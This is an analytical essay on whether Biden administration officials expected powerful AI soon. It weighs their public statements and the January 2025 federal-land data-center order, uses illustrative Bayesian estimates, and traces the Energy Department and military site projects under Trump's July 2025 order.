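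His quoted words are less specific and include no date for the arrival of powerful AI. He warned that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative," and could include the spread of extremely lethal weapons, the loss of many jobs and a great deal of misinformation. He said that government would need a new kind of relationship with private companies that had so much capability. He also said he was not "an AI doomer" and believed that the country could seize the opportunities of AI if it managed the risks.

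The reporters also set out to "distill" his message, writing that America had to quickly perfect a technology that many people believed would be smarter than humans. The Manhattan Project comparison and the phrase "God-like powers" are also the reporters' own.

Sullivan may well have said something like the point about the next few years, since experienced reporters probably would not have invented it. He could have meant that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to cause a catastrophe, or that decisions made in those years about chips, safety standards and talks with China would be hard to reverse and would shape what happened later. An outgoing official who wants his successors to keep his policies has good reason to make the second argument, and he could make it without expecting AGI soon.

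Axios also reported that its private conversations with senior Biden officials all came back to China. The officials said they had judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead in AI. This adds to the evidence from the few people who spoke on the record that officials expected AI to matter strategically, although readers cannot tell who these officials were or exactly what they said. It is not evidence of when they expected AI to match people, because a race with China could matter to them even if it lasted for decades.

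### Economic and environmental accounts of the order

Many statements about the January order hardly depended on powerful AI. According to Nagle, Biden told the public that the order would speed up construction in a way that improved economic competitiveness, national security, AI safety and clean energy. He also promised low prices for consumers and a competitive AI industry. The benefits he mentioned in the statement Parvini quotes, such as curing disease and limiting the effects of climate change, could come from narrow scientific tools.

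In October, Lael Brainard warned about technology moving offshore, and in December the Department of Energy gave an upbeat account of data center demand. Both arguments were also largely economic, and they would hold even if AI became nothing more than a large and profitable industry.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, made only the environmental case. He had warned Biden in December against fast-tracking data centers, but he praised the order for recognizing the risks that their growth posed to the grid and the climate, Parvini reported. He said ratepayers should not have to pay for the "insatiable energy demands" of companies making enormous amounts of money from the AI boom. He assumed energy demand would be very large and wanted the government to control its side effects.

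An official who worked on climate could have supported the order for the same reason. If companies were going to build the data centers anyway, it was better to have some of them on federal land, where they would have to buy clean power for every hour of the day. That official would only have had to expect scaling to continue.

### What Buchanan and Sullivan said after leaving office

Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, came closest to endorsing the expectation of human-level AI. In March 2025, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with him as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan defined AGI in the usual way, by the range of human cognitive tasks it could do. He expected something like it within the next four years, but was not sure it would quite meet that definition. The interview's title went well beyond his answer, since one adviser's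 expectation does not show that the government knows AGI is coming. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article about the interview in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, criticized Klein for treating AGI as almost certainly imminent.

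Sullivan answered a similar question about five months later on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode that 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* dates to August, host Nathan Labenz asked how soon he expected powerful AI. Sullivan said that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser, but he did not think it was inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He said that very smart people disagreed, and that some thought the necessary steps could take quite a long time.

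This nearly matches the answer he gave in October 2024, including some of the same years, so the public record supports his recollection. The emphasis differs slightly. In October he gave the two ends of the range equal standing, while on the podcast he said he built the chance of early arrival into his planning. But he had told the officers in 2024 that the government had to be ready for an early arrival too.

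He also told Labenz that he found it hard to think about ideas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He preferred to start from concrete dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and an adversary gaining a military advantage. He said he took seriously the risk of a superintelligence harming humanity but felt less equipped to deal with it. Most of his reasons for caring about AI could apply well before it reached human level.

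By early 2026, Sullivan was teaching a course on AI and geopolitics at Harvard and had written a Foreign Affairs article with Tal Feldman that described eight possible futures. He discussed the article in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). In one future, superintelligence is close and the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage. The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, called this perhaps the most likely scenario. Sullivan said only that many people believed in it, including the heads of major American AI companies. He found it "totally credible" that rivals could instead copy each advance quickly, which he said would affect how much companies should invest in massive training runs. He declined to judge whether today's language models could lead to much more capable systems or would hit a natural limit.

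In the same interview, Sullivan said that China's ability to generate power for data centers was unmatched, but he called computing power the single most important ingredient in AI's future and spent longer on the need to keep advanced chips out of China. Fourteen months earlier, power had been the one thing that made him nervous. He may have changed his mind because American companies had found ways to keep building. The political debate had also shifted to chip exports because the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which Sullivan opposed.

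Sullivan made a stronger claim about the past in The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (March 2026). Asked about a September 2022 statement that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, he said officials already had "conviction" in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that AI would change almost everything. He said they also saw computing power as the key to leading in AI.

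### Hindsight and later employment

Sullivan was describing his 2022 views more than three years later, when AI had become far more capable and prominent. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having been more confident about it than they were. He was also defending his chip policy against a successor who was loosening it, and the policy looks better if the officials who made it anticipated AI's progress.

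In October 2022 the administration restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, which supports his recollection that officials already thought computing was central. The word "conviction" is harder to reconcile with his October 2024 speech, in which he seriously considered the view that AI would soon stop improving quickly. He could have been sure that AI would eventually change everything but unsure how long it would take. If so, the two statements are consistent, but the later one doesn't show whether he expected powerful AI within a few years.

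Other recollections cannot be checked yet. Sullivan told PBS that his team had sent him memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before the Chinese company surprised the world in early 2025. If so, the White House had better information about Chinese AI than its public statements suggested, but outsiders cannot confirm this until they can read the memos. They also cannot yet read any internal forecasts of when AI would reach human level. Officials may also remember giving the subject more time than they did. Labenz noted that AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's work for most of his four years in the job, when he also dealt with wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

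Chhabra later joined Anthropic, where he is head of national security policy, and he is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Anthropic has published a forecast of five-gigawatt training sites and asked for much of the federal help that the January order was meant to provide. Someone in his position has a professional interest in remembering the order as farsighted and the need for electricity as urgent. He may also have learned things at the company that make fast AI progress seem more obvious in retrospect than it was in January 2025.

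His forecast for 2028 does not have this problem, because he made it while he was still in government. If his views have changed since then, that would not prove that the job changed them. AI companies are likely to hire officials who already take their forecasts seriously, so a former official may have agreed with his employer before he was hired.

Sullivan told Axios that he wanted to work on AI in the private sector, but he became a professor instead. A professor who teaches a course on AI and world politics also benefits if people think the subject is important, though he has less reason than a company employee to favor a particular date. He may have reason to stay vague, since a former national security adviser who predicted AGI by 2027 would look foolish if it had not arrived by then. Buchanan was openly trying to persuade, so he may have spoken more forcefully than he would have in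 a private assessment. His doubt about the next four years is therefore more credible, because leaving it out would have helped his case.

Officials had motives while they were in office too. Chhabra was presenting an order to reporters on the day it came out, and Sullivan spent his last week urging the next administration to keep his policies, so both had reason to make AI sound urgent. But Sullivan said in his October speech that progress might slow down, even though a more confident forecast would have better supported his call for faster action.

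## Does the order show that its authors expected powerful AI soon?

Officials' actions may reveal more about their beliefs than their statements do, especially when the statements are as carefully worded as Sullivan's. The January order set a target of opening very large training sites by the end of 2027, and officials expected these sites to reach several gigawatts. One argument is that nobody would hurry to build such sites without expecting powerful models soon, so the officials who wrote the order must have expected them soon.

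The argument depends on what "powerful" means. If it only means better than the models of January 2025, the argument is sound, because companies want bigger sites to train better models, but the conclusion then adds little to the scaling expectation. The conclusion would be much more interesting if "powerful" meant as capable as a person at almost any cognitive task, but the argument doesn't support that. A company might hurry to avoid losing customers to a rival, and a government might help because it wants the jobs or the clean power plants, or wants to keep the models away from foreign spies.

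The order also had several authors. Della Rocca led the drafting, but economic and climate officials had been involved since the September meeting. Any of them could have supported the order because of just one part of it, so a clause that satisfied the climate staff is weak evidence of what the NSC staff expected of AI.

### What the order cost the people who wrote it

An act is good evidence of a belief if it is a bet, meaning that the person gives something up and benefits only if the belief is true. A farmer who sells her cattle in May because she expects a drought loses a year's income if the rain comes. She would risk very little by only telling her neighbors to expect a drought.

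Biden committed no money to construction and had six days left in office, so someone else would have to answer for the sites if they stood empty in 2028. He also had little reason to think his successor would follow the plan. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* noted that the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to revoke his AI policies. On the CSIS podcast, Joseph Majkut said the chances that agencies would be implementing the order as written a year later were "near zero."

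The plan drew political opposition. In October 2024, advocacy and research organizations wrote to Biden, Zients and Brainard to complain that the White House had announced its priorities for data centers after meeting "special interest groups" (National Consumer Law Center, 2024). Opposition grew in December, when the press reported that Biden might use emergency powers. In a letter released by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024), a coalition accused the administration of considering a plan that cut corners on permits and environmental protection. The next day, five Democratic senators wrote to Biden that they supported American leadership in technology, but asked him not to put the energy needs of technology companies ahead of those of households (U.S. Senate, 2024).

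Major environmental groups warned that using federal land for data centers could "deeply undermine" Biden's climate achievements, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Biden Drafting Plan for Construction of AI Data Centers on Federal Land*. His climate record would outlast his presidency, so he still had something to lose in his last week in office.

Biden lost little political support over the order because it gave critics much of what they wanted, requiring clean power and making companies pay the costs. Environment America had earlier raised concerns about faster permits for AI. After the order came out, one of the group's officials said that it took important steps to protect the environment and people's health (Axios, *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role*, 2025).

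Officials had more at stake when they began the work than when the order was signed in January. The White House set up its task force about eight weeks before an election that Kamala Harris might have won. Her administration would then have had to meet the deadlines, and impossible ones would have embarrassed the same party and perhaps some of the same people. The decision to start is therefore better evidence of conviction than the signature.

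Most of the order would have been useful even if AI had stalled. Axios noted that geothermal companies had long asked Congress for similar help with permits. New electrical transformers can supply hospitals as well as data centers. The offer of land for training sites depended much more on the scaling forecast. But if that forecast had been wrong, companies would not have applied, and the government would have lost little more than its staff's time. Majkut told CSIS listeners that the order created "at least an option, if not a pathway" for the largest companies. Because the offer risked so little, it is weak evidence that officials expected powerful AI soon. They could have made it even if they thought that was unlikely.

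### Provisions that suit an early arrival

An official who expected powerful AI within a few years would want some of the order's terms, most obviously the 2027 target. In the Federal Register text, Biden also told the secretaries to leave room for companies to start running their sites earlier, even below full capacity.

But companies want to open early whatever they expect of AI. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that a developer could earn a large premium by getting its models running six to twelve months sooner. The construction schedule was not especially fast, either. The lease terms allowed two years from breaking ground to full operation, about as long as a typical large American data center took from approval to running chips. Biden mainly wanted to shorten the wait for permits and power. Doing this for sites of several gigawatts would still have been very ambitious, but officials could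 want shorter waits without believing AGI was imminent.

The federal sites were for training. Officials may have chosen this use because they thought the next few training runs would be decisive, or because they started from the land they had, and remote sites suit training better than serving customers. The order's nationwide provisions did not favor training in the same way. Biden directed every federal permitting agency to assign staff to AI projects, including data centers that only run finished models.

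Protecting model weights matters more if the models are likely to be dangerous, but a company's weights are valuable trade secrets even if the model is only a good programming assistant. The government also often attaches security terms to its help with infrastructure. IFP pointed to a 2009 grant program for electric grids, which required cybersecurity plans, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and required companies to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes.

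The requirement that developers work with the AI Safety Institute on testing could mean that officials expected alarming new abilities. Biden wrote of the risks of capabilities that frontier AI "may possess," which shows concern about what future systems might do, though the word "may" commits him to very little. He also told the institute to examine the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, so his officials saw a reason to test existing models too.

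The order's terms for government access fit least well with an expectation of powerful AI soon. Biden wanted agencies to be able to use the models for national security, but as customers paying up to the market rate. An official who thought a model might decide a war would probably have wanted more, such as the right to use it before anyone else. At the start of the order, Biden listed present uses of AI in logistics, military capabilities, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which are reason enough for a government to want a good supplier.

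### Provisions that suit other aims or a later date

There were practical reasons for the clean-power rule, even though it is the clearest case of a term that an official in a great hurry would have left out. Gregory Allen told CSIS listeners that Congress had limited some of the executive branch's important powers to carbon-neutral generation, and that solar was among the fastest kinds of power to add to the grid. Officials who expected an enormous expansion of AI might also have worried more about its emissions. The rule is therefore evidence that officials weren't willing to get the sites on any terms, but not that they expected few sites.

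The labor terms, such as prevailing wages and apprenticeships, had an obvious political purpose for a president who often presented himself as an ally of unions. The order's stated reason was that high standards help ensure "continuous and high-quality work," and a strike or a shortage of electricians could have delayed a site past 2027. Applicants also had to include a plan for labor-related risks from the development and use of AI. That requirement would make sense whether officials expected AI to replace many workers soon or to change only some jobs.

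Reserving a place for a consortium of smaller organizations seems a strange choice if speed is all that matters. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the process could be daunting for newcomers but that shared ownership could reduce the leading companies' dominance of AI. People might want this to promote competition or because they fear what one or two companies might do with very powerful systems, so someone who expected AGI could also have supported the clause.

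Reactors that open by 2035 can't help train a model in 2028, but if AI became extremely useful in 2028, it would probably increase demand for power in 2035. Publishing a list of sites took little effort, and a planner who was unsure when AI would mature would want power plants for both dates.

Other parts of the order had almost nothing to do with when powerful AI would arrive. The Energy Department was to draft requirements for reporting the emissions from making a data center's materials and equipment. It was also to set up a voluntary challenge to reduce "power usage effectiveness," the ratio of a site's total power use to the power that reaches the computers. The goal for federal sites was below 1.1, meaning that cooling and other overhead would use less than 10 percent as much power as the computers. Within 120 days, Trump's national security adviser was to convene agencies to promote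 exports of American nuclear technology.

Most of these terms could serve more than one purpose, so counting how many fit each timeline doesn't settle much. The authors' priorities are clearer where two aims conflicted. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* described reconciling the order's environmental and other aims as a significant challenge. An official certain that human-level AI was about to arrive would have said which aim should give way. Biden kept both the clean-power rule and the 2027 target, but let the secretaries soften the rule if national security required it.

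### Other motives for the order

Allen said on the CSIS podcast that the administration was "not just doing this for AI." He thought officials had noticed that companies were about to spend roughly $300 billion in a year and wanted much of that money to help pay for the transition to clean energy. The order's wording and Biden's comments support this view. Roll Call counted a dozen uses of "clean power" in the order and quoted Biden saying that its measures were meant to speed up that transition without imposing new costs on American families.

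Climate policy explains the clean-power rule and the attention to geothermal energy, but not why Biden wanted frontier models trained at the sites or why the companies had to guard the models' weights. The climate explanation also depends on officials expecting AI to keep scaling. Companies would pay for new clean power plants this way only if they built the data centers, so an official who thought the boom was about to end would have looked for the money somewhere else.

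Majkut considered protecting electricity customers one of the order's two main goals, and noted that those customers are also voters. That goal explains why Biden made developers pay for new transmission lines and asked for a study of electricity prices, but not why he wanted to attract developers to federal land, since he could have protected households without helping the companies. The motive of protecting customers also depends on officials expecting very large new demand.

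The requirement to buy American chips looks like industrial policy. Insurance Journal reported it alongside the more than $30 billion the administration was spending to subsidize chip production. New factories need customers, and AI developers buy many advanced chips. Biden's instruction to consider buying transformers was also meant partly to give manufacturers enough certainty to expand. An official could want these policies for factory jobs or secure supplies, and would only need to expect demand for AI computing to last long enough for the factories to sell their output.

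The organizations behind the October letter suspected, with some grounds, that officials were doing what the companies wanted. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI gave the government its document on five-gigawatt sites after the September meeting. The order also included help with permits that developers were asking for. According to a POLITICO report cited in Scientific American's *Biden Opens Publicly Owned Land to Data Centers Run on Clean Energy*, Biden pushed for the order partly because technology companies were interested in subsidies for building in the Middle East. Google had agreed in November to develop an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

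The companies' requests explain the order's size and dates quite well. They don't explain most of its conditions, since a developer would be unlikely to ask to pay for everyone's environmental reviews or to buy clean power for every hour of the day. Even officials who took the size and dates from the companies had to find them believable enough to spend months on a plan, but they didn't have to believe what the companies said about AGI.

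A departing president can use an order to shape what his successor does, because the successor has to decide to cancel it and may find a list of suitable sites useful even if he dislikes the rest. Axios reported that many details were left to the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress, including exemptions from environmental review that agencies were to propose within 120 days. Allen expected Trump to revise the order but keep the idea of using federal land. If Biden's officials expected the same, they might have included terms they thought would be dropped, such as the clean-power rule, since the next administration could still keep the sites. Because the next administration was likely to rewrite the plan, the strict rule is weak evidence of what Biden's officials would have done themselves.

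Finally, officials could have been insuring against an early arrival that they considered unlikely. Sullivan came closest to this view when he said that the government had to prepare for both rapid progress and a slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program cost $50 million in staff time and would avoid a $5 billion loss if powerful AI arrived by 2028. The program would be worth having if the chance of that arrival were above 1 percent, or above 10 percent if the next president had only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the program. In either case, someone who thought that powerful AI would probably take decades could reasonably support it.

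These motives are compatible, and officials probably had several of them. Climate policy, customer protection and industrial policy are all reasons to act if officials expected companies to build much larger data centers, even if they didn't expect AI models to match humans. These motives explain the order about as well as an expectation of AGI does, but they give little reason to doubt that officials expected scaling to continue.

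### Whether clean power could meet the 2027 target

Tim Fist said on ChinaTalk that gas plants with carbon capture could not be ready in time, which is the most direct objection to the idea that the order's authors put speed first. According to IFP, this was partly because suppliers hesitate to build capacity without firm orders, and customers hesitate to order before suppliers can deliver. New reactors were expected in the 2030s, and Della Rocca himself expected enhanced geothermal systems mainly after 2028. That left a site opening in 2027 with mostly conventional geothermal plants, solar panels with batteries, and clean projects that other developers had already planned.

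The problem was more serious for larger sites. Solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, so a one-gigawatt data center running on solar alone would need about four gigawatts of panels, as well as batteries. Americans installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, so a company with enough land and money might have built that much in two or three years. A five-gigawatt site would need 20 GW of panels, two-thirds of what the whole country installed that year. Fist's criticism is convincing for the sites that Chhabra described to reporters, but less convincing for the smaller ones that the order also allowed.

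According to Allen, officials privately defended the order as basically the most they could do without Congress. That is a fair answer to complaints about environmental reviews, since a president can't repeal the statute that requires them, but a poor one to Fist's point about gas. Biden could have relaxed a condition he had chosen to put in the leases without Congress, except where a particular power applied only to clean energy.

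Biden could also have given developers on federal land more time to add clean power and kept most of the climate benefit. IFP described companies that were using fossil fuels for their data centers at first and promising to add clean power to the grid later. A 2024 Environmental Protection Agency rule on new gas plants also required 90 percent carbon capture but gave owners years to achieve it. Biden's order instead required developers to have their clean supply by the time the data center was running.

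Perhaps the officials who wrote the order were more optimistic than Fist about solar and batteries, or expected the secretaries to make exceptions. They may also have thought that environmental groups would otherwise fight the whole program, which could have delayed the sites even more. But if they had been convinced that a two-year delay would let China reach AGI first, they would have had a very strong reason to include the exception for gas. They didn't include it, which is some evidence against a firm belief in very short timelines, but little evidence about whether they thought early AGI was possible.

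### Larger measures that Biden did not take

The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense. Under Title I, he can require a supplier to fill certain orders before others. Arnab Datta of IFP gave ChinaTalk the example of gas turbines, which the government could have sent to data centers ahead of customers who had ordered them earlier. Title III allows loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. IFP wanted Trump to use both and to appoint an official to coordinate the effort. It also listed ways to speed up or limit environmental reviews on national security grounds, including an emergency procedure that the Defense Department had used around the 1990 Gulf War.

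Using Title I for data centers would have been a bet on AI. Title I does not create any turbines, so putting data centers first would have made another customer wait longer, perhaps a utility that needed to replace an old plant. If the AI boom had collapsed, voters could have blamed the president for higher bills and less reliable power. Public Citizen's *Alarming Plan from White House Would Ramrod AI Data Center Construction* warned of both problems and of more fossil fuel use.

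Biden's officials may have considered using the act. Wolman and Chatterjee (2024), in *White House weighing executive action to spur data centers*, cited two people familiar with the discussions who said the White House was talking about it. They said the plan could let data centers exceed pollution limits, give them priority access to available power, and open federal land. Of these measures, only the offer of land was in the order Biden signed a month later. A White House spokesperson had called the sources' account inaccurate but did not specify on the record which parts were wrong.

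If the report was right, officials considered a stronger plan and chose a weaker one. The opposition that followed may have persuaded them that faster construction wasn't worth the political backlash. They could also have decided that the stronger plan wouldn't work. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that using national security powers without an airtight legal case makes lawsuits more likely, and lawsuits cause delays. Datta added that Biden's earlier use of the act for heat pumps had angered Republicans, and that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew it. Even an official in a great hurry might have avoided emergency powers for any of these reasons.

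A congressional commission had asked for a much larger effort. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted the executive branch to have the money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the necessary supplies a "DX" rating, which would make them a top government priority.

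That program would have explicitly directed public money to AGI. The recommendation gave no date, so a government that adopted it might still have expected AGI to take a long time. But an administration that committed billions of dollars to acquiring AGI would have revealed far more about its expectations than one that offered to lease land.

On the CSIS podcast, the host asked Allen whether Biden's order had created such a project. Allen said he could see similarities, given how much the companies planned to spend that year. The main difference, he said, was that the government would spend no money on it and was trying to remove obstacles for private investors.

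Because the order relied on private investors, its lack of public money is weaker evidence that officials did not expect powerful AI soon. The Manhattan Project needed government money because no company would have built an atomic bomb for sale. In 2025, companies were eager to pay for AI, so an official who expected AGI by 2028 could have thought that permits and power mattered more than another grant. Only Congress could provide money on the scale that the commission had in mind. Biden could have used emergency powers and allowed gas without Congress, so his decisions not to do so are better evidence.

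### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from data, but they help explain why the same order can be strong evidence for the scaling expectation and weak evidence for the human-level one.

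Suppose someone who has not heard of the order thinks there is a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the officials held the scaling expectation. She guesses that they would issue such an order with probability 0.6 if they held it and 0.05 if they didn't, since few people would rush to find land for giant sites they thought nobody would want. By her guesses, the order is 12 times as likely if they held the expectation, so learning of it raises her odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

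For the human-level expectation, she starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Officials who expected AGI within a few years might well issue the order, so she again puts the probability that they would at 0.6. Officials who didn't expect it would have many of the same reasons to act, including climate policy, competition with China and the companies' requests, so she puts their probability at 0.4. The order is only 1.5 times as likely if officials expected AGI that soon, which moves her odds to 1 to 2, or about 33 percent.

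| Expectation | Before the order | Chance of the order if officials held it | Chance if they did not | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Scaling, with stronger rival motives | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Human-level | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Human-level, from a higher starting point | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |

The result for scaling depends heavily on the 0.05. A reader who thinks officials might have issued the order as a gift to the companies or a message to Trump, without believing the forecasts, could raise that number to 0.2, which would make the result 75 percent. The result for the human-level expectation depends more on the starting probability than on the order. If someone started at 50 percent, perhaps after reading Buchanan's interview, the order would raise that only to 60 percent.

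The same method gives a rough idea of how much it matters that Biden did not use emergency powers. Suppose that, among governments that issue an order like this one, 30 percent of those expecting human-level AI soon would also use the Defense Production Act to speed up work on the sites, compared with 5 percent of the others. If Biden had used it, the reader's estimate would have risen from 33 percent to 75 percent. Because he did not, her estimate should fall to about 27 percent, close to what it was before she heard of the order.

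## What became of the plan after January 2025

Donald Trump's appointees at the Energy Department named its 16 possible sites, the January order's first step, about a month late. On 23 July 2025, more than three weeks after the deadline for choosing winners, Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14318 (the July order). He kept the offer of federal land but dropped most of what companies had to do in return.

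### What Trump kept and dropped

Biden had aimed his offer at data centers that could train a leading model. Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers any facility that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data (artificial examples, often used in training). A site used only to run models for customers can therefore qualify on the same terms as one built for the world's largest training run. A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Factories that make turbines, chips or network switches for data centers are eligible too.

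Trump also removed the clean power rule. His order supports gas turbines, equipment for coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run steadily and on demand. It does not list solar or wind. A company may still buy solar and wind power, but it no longer has to match its use hour by hour with new clean generation or capture the carbon from a gas plant. Geothermal is one of the few power sources that both presidents set out to help.

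The two orders differ just as much on money. Biden offered none for construction, while Trump told the secretary of commerce to start a program of financial support, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) put at the top of its summary. The support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy what a project produces. In February 2026 the Energy Department closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which are to add more than 16 GW of generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*. But those loans went to utilities, not to a data center on federal land.

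Biden had planned a single environmental study of the effects that AI data centers have in common. Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing exclusions from environmental review and told them to help write new ones. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give them enough control to require a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. That presumption covers only money, so a lease of federal land could still need a review. Biden had told the Environmental Protection Agency to contact state permitting offices and offer help, while Trump told it to change its own regulations under the Clean Air Act and other laws, including for projects on private land.

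The July order sets no standards for protecting model weights, and it does not require companies to let the government test their models or buy access to them. The passage that lets the secretary of defense lease land on military bases mentions security, but it is about protecting the bases. Under the July order alone, a developer could train a frontier model on federal land with no more oversight than on a private site in Texas, though the secretaries could write stricter terms into individual leases.

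Biden had also told the secretary of state to plan how to coordinate AI infrastructure with allies, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. The July order has no such plan, and no labor standards or quota for American chips. Trump still addressed the concern about household bills, but more loosely. In March 2026 he asked technology companies to commit to developing their own power generation, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026).

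Trump set no date for choosing sites, starting construction or opening a data center. The deadlines in his order apply only to paperwork, such as guidance on reusing polluted land. Although his administration emphasized speed, it dropped Biden's 2027 target, which had been the best evidence that Biden's officials were in a hurry.

### The Energy Department's sites

The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. On 20 March 2026 the government announced that SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, planned a 10-gigawatt (GW) data center there, twice the size that Chhabra had forecast for around 2028. SB Energy also planned 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from gas, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). AP reported that $33.3 billion for the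 gas plants would come from Japan under a trade agreement, and that the partners would spend $4.2 billion on the grid.

OpenAI became the main tenant in August, before the buildings existed. It signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, and Nvidia agreed to back the financing of the first five gigawatts, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Later that month, the Energy Department was still working to complete and sign the leases for Portsmouth and for Paducah, Kentucky, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, so SB Energy may not yet have leased the land.

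It is also unclear whether construction has begun. A photograph in the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) shows two cabinet secretaries and other guests breaking ground with shovels on 20 March. Eight months later, a list of proposed terms from Pike County (2026) still said construction was "expected to begin in 2026." The county proposed to exempt up to 17 data center buildings from property tax for 15 years each, in exchange for payments of up to $1.5 billion. *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026) reports that residents discussed the terms for more than three and a half hours on 24 November. The county's lawyer told them that "nothing has been decided" and that the document was not binding.

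Besides holding a ceremony, however, the developers had already secured high-voltage equipment and other items with long delivery times, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet on the project. Della Rocca had expected transformers alone to take up to three years, so ordering early could affect the opening date more than moving earth in the first few months.

Paducah is another former enrichment plant. The department invited offers in November 2025 and announced on 29 July 2026 that it had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The power company NextEra would build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), which gave 2031 as the completion date. Kentucky's utility regulators still had to approve the power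 supply agreement. Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The department expects cleanup of the land to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

On 20 July 2026, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, announced that it had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government once made plutonium (NNSA, 2026). The site would have about two gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. NNSA stressed that this was not a final lease and that the project still needed permits and safety reviews.

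In October 2025 the department asked for proposals for two pieces of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, totaling 245 acres. Companies responded, but by August 2026 the department was turning them all down for the time being. A spokesman told Pounds that the department would concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky and gave no other reason. Both counties around Oak Ridge had adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these did not apply within the city.

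Reactor plans remained separate, as they had been under Biden. By 2 December 2026 the department had picked Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as possible hosts for a nuclear campus, which may include data centers (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). Idaho, which has a large federal nuclear laboratory, was not picked but was still in talks.

### Military land

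In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for a data center project on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for one on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Both companies still had to negotiate leases. Officials linked the projects to the July order in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* and said that the companies would pay for everything, including eventual dismantling. MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers* reported that the companies could build their own power and water supplies on the bases.

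The Air Force followed in April, offering about 4,700 acres in 12 parcels on three Alaska bases (Jamison 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*). In late November the Army offered land at nine more bases, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to the Sierra Army Depot in California. Proposals were due by 18 January 2027, and the leases would last 25 years (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army evidently did not expect the usual five-year limit on military leases to prevent this.

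The November offer was at least as much about electricity as about AI. The Army preferred projects that combined a power plant with a data center. It would consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone, according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that developers also had to be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid failed. The Army was using the demand for data centers to get backup power that it would otherwise have had to pay for.

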